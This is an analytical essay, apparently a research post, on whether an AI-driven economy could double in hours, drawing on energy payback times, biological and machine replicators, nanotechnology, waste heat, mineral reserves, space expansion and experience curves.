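Binder's example is an aluminium smelting cell with 2.6 TJ (2.6 million MJ) of embodied energy. It produces about 810 tonnes of metal a year, which embodies 62 TJ, so it takes about 16 days to process as much energy as went into building it. If the economy doubled every two weeks, the cell's embodied energy would add about three-quarters to the energy needed to make the metal. If it doubled every six hours, the average cell would be less than nine hours old, and making the metal would require more than forty times as much energy as smelting alone.

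Binder made similar estimates for 36 processes, using the lightest plant that could do each job for a year. The results combine into one equation:

P₀ × g + Q × g² = 1

Here P₀ is the payback time if factories took no energy to build. Q, in square days, measures the burden of building them. It counts each process by its energy use and by how long its plant takes to handle as much energy as went into building the plant. For the on-site system without storage, P₀ is 1.7 days and Q is 77, which gives a doubling time of 6.7 days. Binder then added the time needed to build each plant, typically two to three weeks and up to five for the hottest plants.

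The table shows the shortest doubling times in days at present embodied energies.

| System | Payback alone | With lags | With factories | With factories and all lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On site, no storage | 1.2 | 2.3 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| On site, storage | 3.0 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km, no storage | 8.5 | 9.7 | 19 | 23 |
| 1,000 km, storage | 7.2 | 8.7 | 13 | 16 |

The times in the last column range from a little over one week to a little over three. This range overlaps the 1.3 to 2.3 weeks that Hanson's rule gives for the next regime, so energy supply does not rule that regime out. Freight between factories would lengthen these times, but even with as much as twelve days of transport and waiting on every link in the chain, Binder's doubling times range from about ten days to a month.

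Factories are a much greater obstacle to doubling in hours. For the on-site system without storage, they lengthen the doubling time more than fivefold, even if building them takes no time. If engineers also brought the factories' embodied energy close to the Gibbs floor, so that both P₀ and Q fell fourfold, the equation would give a doubling time of about three days without lags. A six-hour doubling time would require Q to fall nearly 600-fold, from 77 to below 0.13, even if P₀ were zero.

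The plant estimates are the least certain part of the calculation, because Claude supplied both the designs and the building times. Binder checked them against present American industry and found that most real plants embody one to six times as much energy, relative to their throughput, as the estimates assume. With today's factories, the 1,000 km system with storage would double in 32 days instead of 13, not counting lags. An error of that size would move the doubling time further from hours but would not stretch it to years.

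These figures count only what it takes to expand the power supply, so they give the minimum doubling time for an economy that used this system. Other industries also have payback times, because machine tools help make machine tools and steel mills contain steel. With current methods and robots in place of workers, Binder estimates these at 29 days for machine tools, 18 days for iron and steel, and 10 days for computing. All of them would have to fall below 8.7 hours for the economy to double every six hours, which would require an 80-fold improvement for machine tools.

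Binder calculates that with today's methods, free energy would shorten the whole economy's doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half. He thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow a faster economy much, but making robots, vehicles and chips might, since they need long supply chains and are harder to analyse from basic physics.

### Stored fuel, fission and fusion

A coal or nuclear plant doesn't need sunshine, so it can run all night without batteries and stand beside the factory that uses its power. Its energy payback time depends mostly on the weight of its machinery. A hypothetical generator that delivered 1 kW per kilogram and took 50 MJ per kilogram to make would repay its energy in about 14 hours, not counting the mines, pipelines and factories that support it. That is shorter than the solar film's payback time with present processes but longer than its payback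 time at the floor. Binder roughly estimates that the best possible fossil, nuclear and solar systems all have payback times of days to weeks.

World reserves of fossil fuel would last only about four days if energy use doubled every six hours from its present level. The reserves contain about a trillion tonnes of carbon, according to the figures Binder uses. At roughly 30 MJ per kilogram, they could supply the present world rate of about 18 trillion watts for some fifty years, but about sixteen doublings would exhaust them. Counting all known resources would increase the stock at least 7.5-fold but add only about 17 hours.

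Nuclear fuel holds about 3 million MJ per kilogram, some 70,000 times as much as oil, so the weight of fuel would hardly matter at first. But exponential growth quickly uses up even a very large stock. A supply with 10,000 times the energy of fossil reserves would last only about thirteen doublings longer than those reserves, or a little over three days.

Construction time limits the growth of nuclear power before fuel supply does. Binder rejects fission as a basis for very fast growth because reactors are large and slow to build, and expects fusion, which is still speculative, to be worse. By the lag equation, a one-month construction time would keep the doubling time above four days even if a reactor took only an hour to generate the energy used to build it. Reactors small enough to be built on a production line in hours would avoid much of that delay, but nobody has shown how to build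 one, and the production line would need to double just as fast.

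## Small replicators: microbes, insects and nanotechnology

Living cells are the only known systems that copy themselves in hours. A cell contains all the machinery that makes the next cell, so it needs no separate factories. The fastest bacteria double in less than ten minutes, much faster than the doubling times that Hanson's rule gives after two jumps. But they only make more bacteria, and most need food that something else has made.

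### Measured doubling times

*Vibrio natriegens*, isolated from salt marsh mud in 1961, is the fastest-growing harmless bacterium known. It doubles in 9.4 minutes in a rich broth, according to *High-cell-density fed-batch cultivations of Vibrio natriegens*, less than half the time that the common laboratory bacterium *E. coli* needs. One likely reason is its large supply of ribosomes, the molecular machines that make a cell's proteins. *Is faster always better?* reports at least 13 sets of genes for ribosomal RNA in *V. natriegens*, compared with 7 in *E. coli*.

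Growth this fast is always brief. *Unraveling the impact of pH, sodium concentration, and medium osmolality* notes that researchers have seen the record rates mainly in rich broths and for short periods. If a single bacterium weighing 10^-15 kg and its descendants kept doubling every 9.4 minutes, they would outweigh the Earth in under 21 hours.

The fastest-growing organisms that live on light are microalgae and cyanobacteria (photosynthetic bacteria). *Synechococcus elongatus UTEX 2973, a fast growing cyanobacterial chassis for biosynthesis* reports that UTEX 2973 doubled in 1.9 hours at 41 °C, under constant light and with extra carbon dioxide. Researchers recovered this fast strain from a single colony of a parent strain that had slowed over decades in a culture collection. *Genomic analysis and biochemical profiling of an unaxenic strain of Synechococcus sp* cites 1.5 hours for UTEX 2973,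 but reports about 8 hours for a newly discovered strain from the Peruvian Amazon. Another strain doubles in 2.3 hours on ordinary air, according to *Genome Features and Biochemical Characteristics*. The marine microalga *Picochlorum celeri* doubles in about 2 hours, according to *Picochlorum celeri as a model system for robust outdoor algal growth*.

Larger organisms double more slowly. The fastest-growing flowering plant on record, a tiny duckweed, doubles in 29 hours. Duckweeds usually take much longer, and four species in *Growth Variation Among Thai Duckweed Species Under Axenic Conditions* took between 4 and 28 days.

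Forethought estimates that fruit fly populations can double in about one day and rat populations in about six weeks. The fruit fly figure is calculated by assuming that females lay 100 eggs a day and that every egg becomes an adult a week later. The rat figure comes from an Indian school textbook. *Resistance to insect growth regulators and age-stage, two-sex life table* gives measured rates for house flies from Saudi dairies, whose populations took 3.7 to 5.9 days to double, so one day is probably optimistic for insects in general.

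| Organism | Doubling time | What it lives on |
|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens* (bacterium) | 9.4 minutes | Rich broth |
| *Synechococcus* UTEX 2973 (cyanobacterium) | 1.5 to 2.1 hours | Light, carbon dioxide, minerals |
| *Picochlorum celeri* (microalga) | About 2 hours | Light, carbon dioxide, seawater, simple nutrients |
| *Wolffia microscopica* (duckweed) | 29 hours | Light and a nutrient solution |
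| Fruit fly | About 1 day, calculated | Ready-made food |
| House fly | 3.7 to 5.9 days | Ready-made food |
| Rat | About 6 weeks | Ready-made food |

### Ready-made food and raw materials

A rich broth contains amino acids and other molecules that a bacterium would otherwise have to make, and the bacterium gets its energy by breaking some of them down. Biologists call organisms that live this way heterotrophs. Autotrophs, such as algae and duckweed, build themselves from carbon dioxide, water and minerals, usually with energy from light.

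UTEX 2973 takes about twelve times as long to double as *Vibrio*. Its need to make its own food explains only part of the difference, since yeast grows about as slowly even on ready-made food.

Heterotrophs can multiply only until their food runs out, and in the long run their food supply grows no faster than the organisms that make it. A tonne of sugar might become half a tonne of bacteria, however quickly the bacteria double. A factory that copies itself from a stockpile of finished motors and chips is limited in the same way. An economy as a whole has no outside supplier, so autotrophs are the better comparison.

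Autotrophs soon run short of light because crowded cells shade one another. *Cas9 deletion of lutein biosynthesis in the marine alga Picochlorum celeri* reports an average outdoor yield of about 31 grams per square metre a day over four months. If all that growth happened in twelve hours of daylight, it would be 2.6 grams an hour, enough for only about 7 grams of algae to double every two hours. At 100 grams per square metre, the algae in a pond would take more than two days to double. Algae can therefore keep doubling in hours only if they stay in a very thin layer, which needs twice the area after each doubling.

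### Why small machines copy faster

If a robot arm and everything it handles shrink tenfold, but its hand still moves at one metre a second, each movement covers a tenth of the distance and takes a tenth of the time. The arm still needs the same number of movements to build a copy of itself, so it finishes the copy in a tenth of the time.

Small objects also have more surface area for their mass. A cube with sides of length L has a surface area of 6L² and a volume of L³, so its surface area per unit of volume is 6/L. A bacterium a thousandth of a millimetre across has a million times as much surface area per kilogram as a machine one metre across. This lets it take in materials and get rid of heat much faster for its size.

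Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial replicators, some of them only designs. The trend was

t = 1.78 × 10^7 × M^(1/4)

where t is in seconds and M in kilograms. It gives about 53 minutes for a bacterium and almost seven months for a one-kilogram replicator. To copy itself in six hours, a replicator on the trend line would have to weigh about two billionths of a gram, roughly as much as one large cell.

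The trend is only a rough guide for machines. A NASA design from the early 1980s for a 100-tonne factory on the Moon was supposed to copy itself in one year, while the formula gives ten years. Geometry also suggests a different exponent, because a machine's replication time should be proportional to its length, and so to the cube root of its mass. Freitas and Merkle note that no one has established which rule artificial replicators would follow.

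### A machine shop at one-fifth scale

In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, Carl Feynman (2024) applied the geometric rule to ordinary metalworking. He designed the Autofac, a metal shed that measures one metre on each side and weighs about 50 kilograms. It contains a small two-armed robot, a lathe, a milling machine and other tools at about a fifth of their usual size. AI software in a distant data centre would control it.

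He started with how long a human machinist would take to build all the machines in a full-sized shop. He took the price of the machines, subtracted the cost of the steel, and treated the rest as wages, which gave about a year of work. A professional machinist thought this was about right. He then made three adjustments:

- Machines five times smaller work five times faster.
- The robot never rests, which makes it four times faster than a person working normal hours.
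- It is clumsier than a person, which doubles the time.

One year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year, or about five weeks

A full-sized robotic shop would take about 25 weeks to copy itself. It would weigh 125 times as much as an Autofac, but after about ten months one Autofac's descendants would outweigh those of one full-sized shop. Small Autofacs could also build larger ones. Because larger ones copy themselves more slowly, Carl Feynman's best plan is to do nearly all the copying at the smallest scale and build full-sized machines only at the end.

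By the same rule, a shop that copied itself in six hours would have to be about 730 times smaller than a full-sized one. It would be 7 millimetres across, with a robot 2 millimetres tall. A machinist's usual tolerance of a hundredth of a millimetre would shrink to about 14 nanometres, the width of a few dozen atoms. Carl Feynman stopped at one-fifth scale because he didn't want to rely on techniques that only watchmakers use.

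Some processes do not speed up in this way:

- Electric motors have to be larger relative to the rest of the machine as everything shrinks.
- Small ovens lose heat too easily.
- Steel mills have a minimum size because a small pool of molten steel cools too quickly. Carl Feynman guesses that the smallest sensible batch is a cubic metre, enough for about 100 Autofacs.
- Wind turbines produce far more power when they are tall, so many Autofacs would have to share one.

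These exceptions do not stop an Autofac from copying itself, but they mean it needs full-sized industry around it. It also needs a "starter pack" of about one kilogram, containing electronics, copper wire, grinding wheels and other parts it cannot make. These parts are about 2% of its materials by weight, but a reader commented under *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* that most of the effort goes into such parts, because steel is relatively easy to work. The same reader thought a remote-controlled Autofac had been technically possible for decades but could not compete on cost.

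The objection matters more as the number of Autofacs grows. Carl Feynman's plan puts a billion of them on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic after three years, which requires outside factories to supply a billion starter packs. Electronics production would then have to grow as fast as the number of Autofacs. An Autofac is therefore like a heterotroph, because it depends on electronics made elsewhere, and its five-week doubling time applies only while Autofacs use a small share of the wider economy's output. Still, five weeks is much longer than the fastest doubling times that Binder allows for an expanding power supply, so the estimate is not absurd for metalworking alone.

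### Molecular manufacturing

Machines shrunk as far as physics allows would place individual molecules. In a 1959 speech described in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the physicist Richard Feynman proposed starting with a remote-controlled machine shop that would build a copy of itself four times smaller. That copy would build a still smaller one, and so on.

The engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. He proposed tiny arms that hold reactive molecules and press them against a workpiece exactly where a new chemical bond should form. Each arm would perform about a million operations a second. At one atom per operation, an arm made of a few million atoms could process its own mass in seconds. *Nanosystems* claims that complete production systems could double their capital in less than 10,000 seconds, or under three hours.

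Drexler proposed making large objects by convergent assembly, in which small robots build blocks, larger robots join the blocks, and so on. If each robot joins a thousand pieces, it takes only ten levels of assembly to get from molecules to a car, according to a passage by Drexler quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Suppose the largest robot needs ten seconds for each of its thousand pieces, or 2.8 hours in total. The pieces one level down are a tenth as long and take a tenth of the time to join, so that level takes 17 minutes, and the one below it takes less than two. With enough small robots working in parallel, all the lower levels together add less than twenty minutes. If the molecular machinery worked, large products could be ready within hours.

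Freitas and Merkle expect replicators based on nanotechnology to copy themselves in about 1,000 seconds. They also say such replicators could grow a millionfold in about two and a half days, but a millionfold increase is about twenty doublings, which would take only five and a half hours at 1,000 seconds each. Two and a half days would fit a replication time closer to Drexler's 10,000 seconds.

Either speed would need a great deal of power. Turning carbon dioxide into a kilogram of solid carbon takes at least 33 MJ. If carbon machines doubled every 1,000 seconds, each kilogram would therefore need at least 23 kilowatts, or all the midday sunlight falling on 23 square metres. Designers usually avoid much of this energy requirement by supplying their machines with purified hydrocarbons, which someone else then has to make.

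Freitas and Merkle say their own detailed design, the Merkle-Freitas assembler, would have to copy itself at least a thousand times faster to match living things of its size, though it would still be at least ten times faster than conventional industrial machinery. They think later designs could probably beat biology.

The best-known critic of molecular assemblers was Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon. He argued in 2001 that a reaction involves many neighbouring atoms, and that there isn't room around it for all the "fingers" needed to control them. He added that the fingers would stick to the atoms they were moving. Drexler replied that his design brings whole reactive molecules together without such fingers, much as enzymes and ribosomes do. Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, which greatly limits what they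 can make, and that pushing molecules together without something like an enzyme would rarely produce the intended reaction.

The ribosome shows that a molecular machine can build other machines to an exact plan, so a general claim that assemblers are impossible can't be right. But it works with soft materials in warm water, while Drexler's proposed machines would be hard and mostly work in a vacuum. The physicist Richard Jones later argued that this difference matters because very small, stiff parts might change shape at their surfaces, shake with heat and lose a lot of energy to friction. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that no one could yet reliably predict how fast or accurate such manufacturing would be.

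Experiments since then have demonstrated parts of the idea, but none has come close to a self-copying factory. Physicists had already arranged single atoms on a surface with a scanning microscope in 1989. In 2013, David Leigh's group at Manchester reported a synthetic molecular machine that joined amino acids in a set order. The machine took hours to add each amino acid, while a ribosome adds several every second. In 2021, researchers in Vermont and Massachusetts showed that clusters of frog cells could push loose cells together into new clusters, but the researchers had to supply the living cells. Freitas and Merkle describe a LEGO robot that assembled copies of itself very quickly, partly because it was simple. As of October 2026, there is no known public demonstration of a machine that builds a complete copy of itself from simple molecules.

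### From a replicator to an economy

Even a perfect replicator must make something besides copies of itself to support an economy. Binder points out that the fastest-growing algae cannot generate electricity, maintain a large, stable structure or carry energy over long distances. Organisms like these could not power industry, however quickly they doubled.

Forethought also starts from the problem that replicators would have to be complex enough to make the machines that eventually make everything in a modern economy. They might do so by instinct, as when a caterpillar stops growing and becomes a moth, or by following instructions from AI. Forethought considers bacteria too simple, so it looks at animals with brains, which can respond in complicated ways to what they sense. From fruit flies it estimates a fastest doubling time of days, and from rats a more cautious one of weeks. It concludes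 that the number of robots could eventually double in a few days or weeks, although in its rough extrapolation of falling robot costs, the doubling time drops below a day before robots fill the Earth.

The animals are a weak guide to that limit. Fruit flies and rats eat other organisms, so their doubling times leave out the work of growing their food. They also cannot make a wire or a transistor, and having a brain does little to change that. Forethought admits that no one can program a fruit fly like a computer. But replicators may not need a brain. They could be as simple as bacteria if they received instructions from outside, as Carl Feynman's Autofac does, and if the computers sending those instructions could keep up.

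A reader's comment under Forethought's note suggests combining the speed of small organisms with the abilities of large ones. Something like fruit flies would multiply quickly, then merge and transform into large biological robots, much as an insect rebuilds its body during metamorphosis. Those robots would build ordinary mines and factories. The stock of living material might double in days, but growth after that would be limited by how fast factories can expand.

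Products that take a long time to make hold back the economy's growth only if the replicators need them to make more replicators. Suppose replicators double every six hours using only sunlight and soil, and spend a tenth of their effort building cars. Even if each car takes a week to build, the number of cars finished per day will also double every six hours once the first ones are ready. But if the replicators need chips to make more replicators, and chips take a week to make, a six-hour doubling time is practically impossible.

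A nanotechnological economy could double in hours only if everything its replicators need, including power, materials and control, were available within hours. Algae come close to meeting this condition because they use sunlight and common elements available where they float. Industry uses metals that are concentrated in a few places, and computers and power lines that connect distant sites. To double as quickly, replicators would have to make conductors, processors and structures from nearby materials.

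Small replicators would also have to keep moving into new territory. If a circular colony covers the ground and doubles its area every six hours, its edge has to advance at about 60 kilometres an hour by the time its radius reaches 1,000 kilometres, and the speed rises as the colony grows. This doesn't rule out fast growth, because aircraft could scatter seeds ahead of the edge, but even replicators that do all their work locally need transport to spread.

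Binder leaves atom-by-atom manufacturing out of the main calculations but considers how it would change them. If an economy based on nanotechnology had to store power overnight and send it across a country, it would face the same limits on batteries and wires as one using any other technology, and Binder expects it would double in weeks.

If all the work took place where the power was collected, the thickness of the solar panels would become the main limit. Binder writes that energy requirements alone cannot then rule out energy production doubling in several days. That is still more than ten times longer than six hours.

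## How many doublings are left, and how far learning can shorten them

An economy that doubles every few days, let alone every few hours, soon needs more energy than the whole Earth receives. The number of doublings left before it reaches a limit is

n = log₂(limit / present use)

Raising the limit tenfold adds only 3.3 doublings, which would take 20 hours at six hours each. The estimated number of doublings left is therefore fairly reliable even when the limit is a rough guess.

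*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts the world's energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours. Dividing by the 8,766 hours in a year gives an average of about 20 terawatts (TW), or 2 × 10^13 W.

### Sunlight

The sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere carries 1.73 × 10^17 W, according to Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. To estimate how many robots the Earth could power, Forethought supposes that they could use 5% of it. The Sun's whole output is about 3.8 × 10^26 W. Dividing each figure by present use gives:

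5% of the sunlight reaching Earth: 8.7 × 10^15 / 2 × 10^13 = 430, or 8.8 doublings

All the sunlight reaching Earth: 1.73 × 10^17 / 2 × 10^13 = 8,650, or 13.1 doublings

The Sun's whole output: 3.8 × 10^26 / 2 × 10^13 = 1.9 × 10^13, or 44 doublings

An economy that doubled every six hours would complete nine doublings in just over two days, 13 in a little over three days, and 44 in 11 days.

Binder's thin solar film would fall short of 5% even if it covered all the land on Earth, including forests and cities. It delivers about 40 W per square metre at a sunny site, and at that rate it would supply about 6,000 TW, which is only 8.2 doublings. Reaching 5% would take either floating panels or much better cells. Perfect two-layer cells could do it on about four-fifths of the land.

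Nine doublings is therefore a generous estimate of the practical room for growth on Earth. But electricity does more useful work than the same amount of energy in fuel, which makes up most of today's 20 TW, so a fully electric economy might gain the equivalent of about one more doubling.

### Waste heat

Nuclear power needs no land for panels, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Balbi and Lingam's formula for the resulting warming amounts to

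ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

Here T₀ is the present average temperature, 288 K (15 °C), and Q is the extra heat in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The Earth absorbs about 238 W of sunlight per square metre. Q is now about 0.04, which warms the Earth by about a hundredth of a degree. Greenhouse gases add 2.7 W per square metre.

The table applies the formula to fossil, nuclear and other non-solar power. Balbi and Lingam discuss the first three thresholds. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) uses the last, the boiling point of water.

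| Warming | Likely effect | Power, in TW | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | Possible global collapse of biodiversity | 10,000 | 9.0 |
| 12 °C | Too hot for people and most other mammals over large areas | 22,000 | 10.1 |
| 42 °C | The planet may start losing its water to space | 88,000 | 12.1 |
| 85 °C | The average temperature reaches 100 °C | 220,000 | 13.4 |

An economy of machines might keep growing after mammals could no longer survive outdoors, but it would gain only about three more doublings before the seas boiled. The real limits are probably somewhat lower, because the formula leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour in the air. When Balbi and Lingam compared the formula with climate simulations of heavily industrialised regions, it gave 0.36 °C of warming, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

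Shading the Earth would leave room for a little more growth. The planet absorbs about 120,000 TW of sunlight. If mirrors in orbit blocked all of it, there would be no daylight, but power plants could release that much heat without any warming. Energy use could then double 12.6 times from today's level.

Solar power heats the planet less, because it adds only the heat from sunlight that the ground would have reflected, about 30% of what falls on it. Mullan and Haqq-Misra calculate that perfectly black collectors could gather 69,000 TW before causing 12 °C of warming, but the collectors would cover 40% of the Earth's surface. They also count all the absorbed light as useful power. If the collectors turned only 20% of it into electricity, as Binder's film does after losses, they would yield about 14,000 TW, or 9.4 doublings.

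These temperatures assume the planet has had time to warm up, but an economy that doubled in hours would grow much faster than the Earth could heat. An economy that reached 22,000 TW by doubling every six hours would have used about 7 × 10^20 joules along the way. Warming the atmosphere by one degree takes about 5 × 10^21 joules, so the air would be only about 0.1 °C warmer. At 22,000 TW, the air would then warm by roughly 0.4 °C a day if it alone took up the heat. The oceans can absorb far more and would spread the full warming over years. So waste heat would not stop a burst of growth, but it would force the economy to shrink or move off the planet not long afterwards.

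### Minerals

Binder also compared the materials in his solar power system with known deposits. In the table, "reserves" are deposits that companies could profitably mine today, and "resources" also include deposits they might mine later. The amounts of material are for a system with batteries and a thousand kilometres of power line.

| Element | Reserves run out at | Doublings from today | Doublings using all resources |
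|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 61 TW | 1.6 | No estimate |
| Iodine | 69 TW | 1.8 | Enough to cover all land |
| Tin | 490 TW | 4.6 | No estimate |
| Nickel | 540 TW | 4.8 | At least 6.1 |
| Copper | 1,100 TW | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Iron | 3,200 TW | 7.3 | Enough to cover all land |

Binder's figures suggest that known copper resources would run out at about 1,700 TW, with panels on a little over a quarter of the land. However, he writes that copper would become a limit only once panels covered most of the land.

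Even so, none of these shortages looks insurmountable. Only the light-absorbing layer needs caesium, and Binder thinks other recipes could do without it. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Binder notes that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would barely slow growth. Forethought also expects energy to run short before materials, since capable machines can consist mostly of carbon, oxygen and other common elements, as human bodies do.

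Those arguments are convincing for an economy that doubles every year, but less convincing for one that doubles every six hours. The faster economy would run out of copper about a day after it ran out of caesium, so it would need to have designed and tested every substitute, and built the plants to make them, before the burst began.

### Expansion into space

Most of the 44 doublings counted earlier would have to happen in space. According to *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020), once the economy on Earth can grow no further, growth of just 1% a year would require a space economy as large as the Earth's within 70 years. Starting one would take decades of investment. If the economy doubled every six hours, it would have to build an economy as large as the Earth's in space in six hours, and twice as much in the next six.

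*How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019) considers a space economy that grows by 10% a year and is worth $4,200 trillion after a century. That century of growth is about 14 doublings, which would take three and a half days at six hours each. But the paper warns that exponential growth ordinarily tapers off, and that geometry makes this unavoidable in space.

Suppose settlers spread out in all directions at a fixed top speed v. After a time t they have reached a volume of

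V = (4/3) × π × (v × t)³

To double the volume they fill, the settlers have to multiply the elapsed time by the cube root of 2, or 1.26. If they spend the first century filling a sphere, the next doubling takes 26 years. After 1,000 years, a doubling takes 260 years. Resources still increase without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Eventually the settlers would reach the top and bottom of the galaxy's thin disc, and the volume would then grow only as the square of time.

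For exponential growth to continue, the edge of the sphere has to move faster and faster. If resources are spread evenly and grow at a rate g, the edge reaches the speed v at a radius of

r = 3v / g

When v is the speed of light, this is the "light cage limit" that *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) credits to McInnes. At growth of 2% a year, the radius is 150 light-years. At a doubling time of six hours, it is 26 light-hours, about six times the distance to Neptune. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than a thousand times as far away as that radius.

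Real spacecraft are much slower than light. The fastest so far has reached about 190 km a second, by falling close to the Sun. If that were the top speed, a sphere of resources could double in volume every six hours only until its radius was about 18 million km, less than half the distance to Venus at its closest. The economy could use the Moon and some passing asteroids, but its growth would have to slow before it reached another planet.

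The same limit applies to a doubling time of a month. Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*, a series of blog posts, calculates that an economy could double at most about 250 times before there was more than one present-day world economy for every atom in the galaxy. Doubling monthly, it would get there in about 20 years, but light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. The economy's edge would have to move at the speed of light by the time it was about a third of a light-year out, long before it reached another star. That leaves the Solar System, where 44 doublings of power would take less than four years.

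### Experience curves

So far the doubling time has been treated as fixed, but unit costs usually fall as an industry gains experience. An experience curve describes the observed fall each time cumulative production doubles. Binder points out that his estimate of yearly doubling assumes no new technology, and that this assumption would fail within a few doublings because AI workers would by then greatly outnumber people.

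Forethought uses experience curves to estimate how far the doubling time of robots might fall. If robots cost half as much to make, the same effort produces twice as many, so their growth rate doubles. Starting from a doubling time T₀, the doubling time after n doublings is then

T = T₀ × 2^(−n/h)

Here h is the number of doublings it takes to halve the cost. Forethought collected values of h from other research:

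| Sector | Doublings of production that halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Farming | 2 to 10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Robots | 1 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |

The robot figure comes from the investment company ARK Invest, which did not publish its data. The figures for farming, chips and the whole economy measure cumulative research spending instead of the number of units made. Forethought settles on a range of one to five, with three as the middle value.

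It then counts the doublings left. Companies have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots so far. If a robot used as much power as a human body, about 100 W, then 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run about 10^14 of them. Going from 10^5 to 10^14 is a billionfold increase, or 30 doublings. If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, it would halve ten times, from one year to 8.6 hours.

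| Doublings completed | Number of robots | Years since the start | Next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 1 year |
| 9 | 51 million | 4.24 | 6.5 weeks |
| 18 | 26 billion | 4.77 | 5.7 days |
| 26 | 6.7 trillion | 4.84 | 22 hours |
| 30 | 107 trillion | 4.84 | No room left |

The whole process takes about five years, and the first nine doublings take most of that time. Only the last four doublings take less than a day each. Together they take about two and a half days, and the last one takes almost 11 hours. So even on this calculation, the economy doubles in hours only briefly at the end, and the Earth is full before robots can double in six hours.

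Each doubling takes 79% as long as the one before, so growth is hyperbolic. Without a limit on the number of robots, the formula would give infinitely many less than two days after the thirtieth doubling. The result therefore depends heavily on how many doublings one counts.

### Counting energy instead of robots

The count reaches 30 doublings because humanoid robots start from almost nothing. At 100 W each, 200 billion of them would use 20 TW, as much power as the whole world uses now. Growing from 100,000 robots to 200 billion takes 21 doublings, so only the last nine would require more power than the world already uses.

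During those 21 doublings, robot makers would learn a great deal about making robots, and the formula would bring the doubling time down from a year to three days. But further growth would depend on steel mills, copper mines and power plants, which would have grown much less and gained much less experience. In Binder's model, even free robots would speed up growth only slightly. Forethought acknowledges that its calculation leaves out factories, machines and infrastructure, and that any of these could hold back growth if it improved more slowly.

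A fairer test starts from the size of the whole economy, with room for nine doublings of energy. If the economy takes a year to double at first and three doublings halve that time, the result is

1 year × 2^(−9/3) = 1/8 of a year, or about six and a half weeks

The same change matters at either end of Forethought's range:

| Doublings that halve the doubling time | Final doubling time, counting robots (30 doublings) | Final doubling time, counting energy (9 doublings) |
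|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 seconds | 17 hours |
| 3 | 8.6 hours | 6.5 weeks |
| 5 | 5.7 days | 15 weeks |

A doubling time of 0.03 seconds is absurd, and counting energy gives more believable answers. Even with the fastest learning, no doubling would take less than a day, because the ninth would take 34 hours and there would be no room for a tenth.

Nine doublings may still be slightly too many, because experience depends on everything an industry has ever made, including equipment it has since scrapped. If the world has built twice as much capital in total as it has now, multiplying the present stock by 512 would double cumulative production only eight times.

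Starting from a shorter doubling time would help more. Binder thinks known methods might double an automated economy in about six months. If every three doublings halve that time, nine doublings of energy would cut it to a little over three weeks. That is close to the one to three weeks he calculated for solar power systems from their materials and delays. The two calculations share some assumptions but use quite different methods, so doubling in weeks looks reasonably plausible.

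Forethought's estimate of how many robots the Earth could support also depends heavily on how much power each one needs. People use about 2,400 W each, counting the energy that goes into their homes, vehicles and goods. If a robot and the industry behind it needed the same, the Earth could support about 4 trillion robots instead of 100 trillion. That would allow 25 doublings, and the final doubling would take about a day instead of nine hours.

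### Learning without physical growth

A good objection to counting energy is that an economy can learn without getting bigger. AI researchers could improve factory designs in simulation, and better software could let the same computers do far more research. If so, knowledge could double many more times than the power supply.

Shortening the economy's doubling time from one year to six hours means making growth 1,461 times faster, or halving the doubling time about ten and a half times. If each halving takes three doublings of cumulative research, the whole change takes between 31 and 32 doublings. If energy use doubled only nine times over that period, each unit of energy would have to support about six million times as much research as before.

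Gains that large might be possible in pure calculation, but research on materials and machines also needs experiments, which take equipment and time. Cheaper production is not always faster, since a chip that costs half as much may still take three months to make. So research could plausibly shorten the doubling time to well below six weeks, but there is little reason to expect it to reach six hours.

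The economy could also keep learning by growing in space. If each halving of the doubling time takes three doublings of the economy, its energy use would have to be more than 300,000 times all the sunlight reaching Earth before it could double in six hours. Collectors near the Earth could in principle gather that much energy, and if they were made of film as light as Binder's, they would need only about 0.03% of the Moon's mass. But the economy would have to double more than twenty times beyond what the Earth has room for. Almost all industry would be in space by then, and no one has measured how quickly such an industry would learn.

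### Room for a regime after the next

In Hanson's fit, output doubled 8.9 times under hunting and 7.6 times under farming. If energy use doubled 7.6 times in the next regime, it would rise 194-fold to about 3,900 TW, almost two-thirds of what Binder's film could supply from all the land on Earth. If it doubled 8.9 times, it would reach about 9,600 TW, more than 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

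One more regime of ordinary length would therefore use most or all of the practical room for growth. After 7.6 doublings, energy use could double only about once more before reaching 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A successor regime that doubled in hours would reach that level in about seven hours. If it could use all of that sunlight, it would have room for five or six doublings, which would take less than a day and a half.

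Industry may use up some of this room before a new regime begins. Mullan and Haqq-Misra find that energy use has recently grown by about 2% a year, which doubles it every 35 years. If that continued for 70 years, energy use would double twice, and a regime that began then would have room for seven doublings instead of nine.

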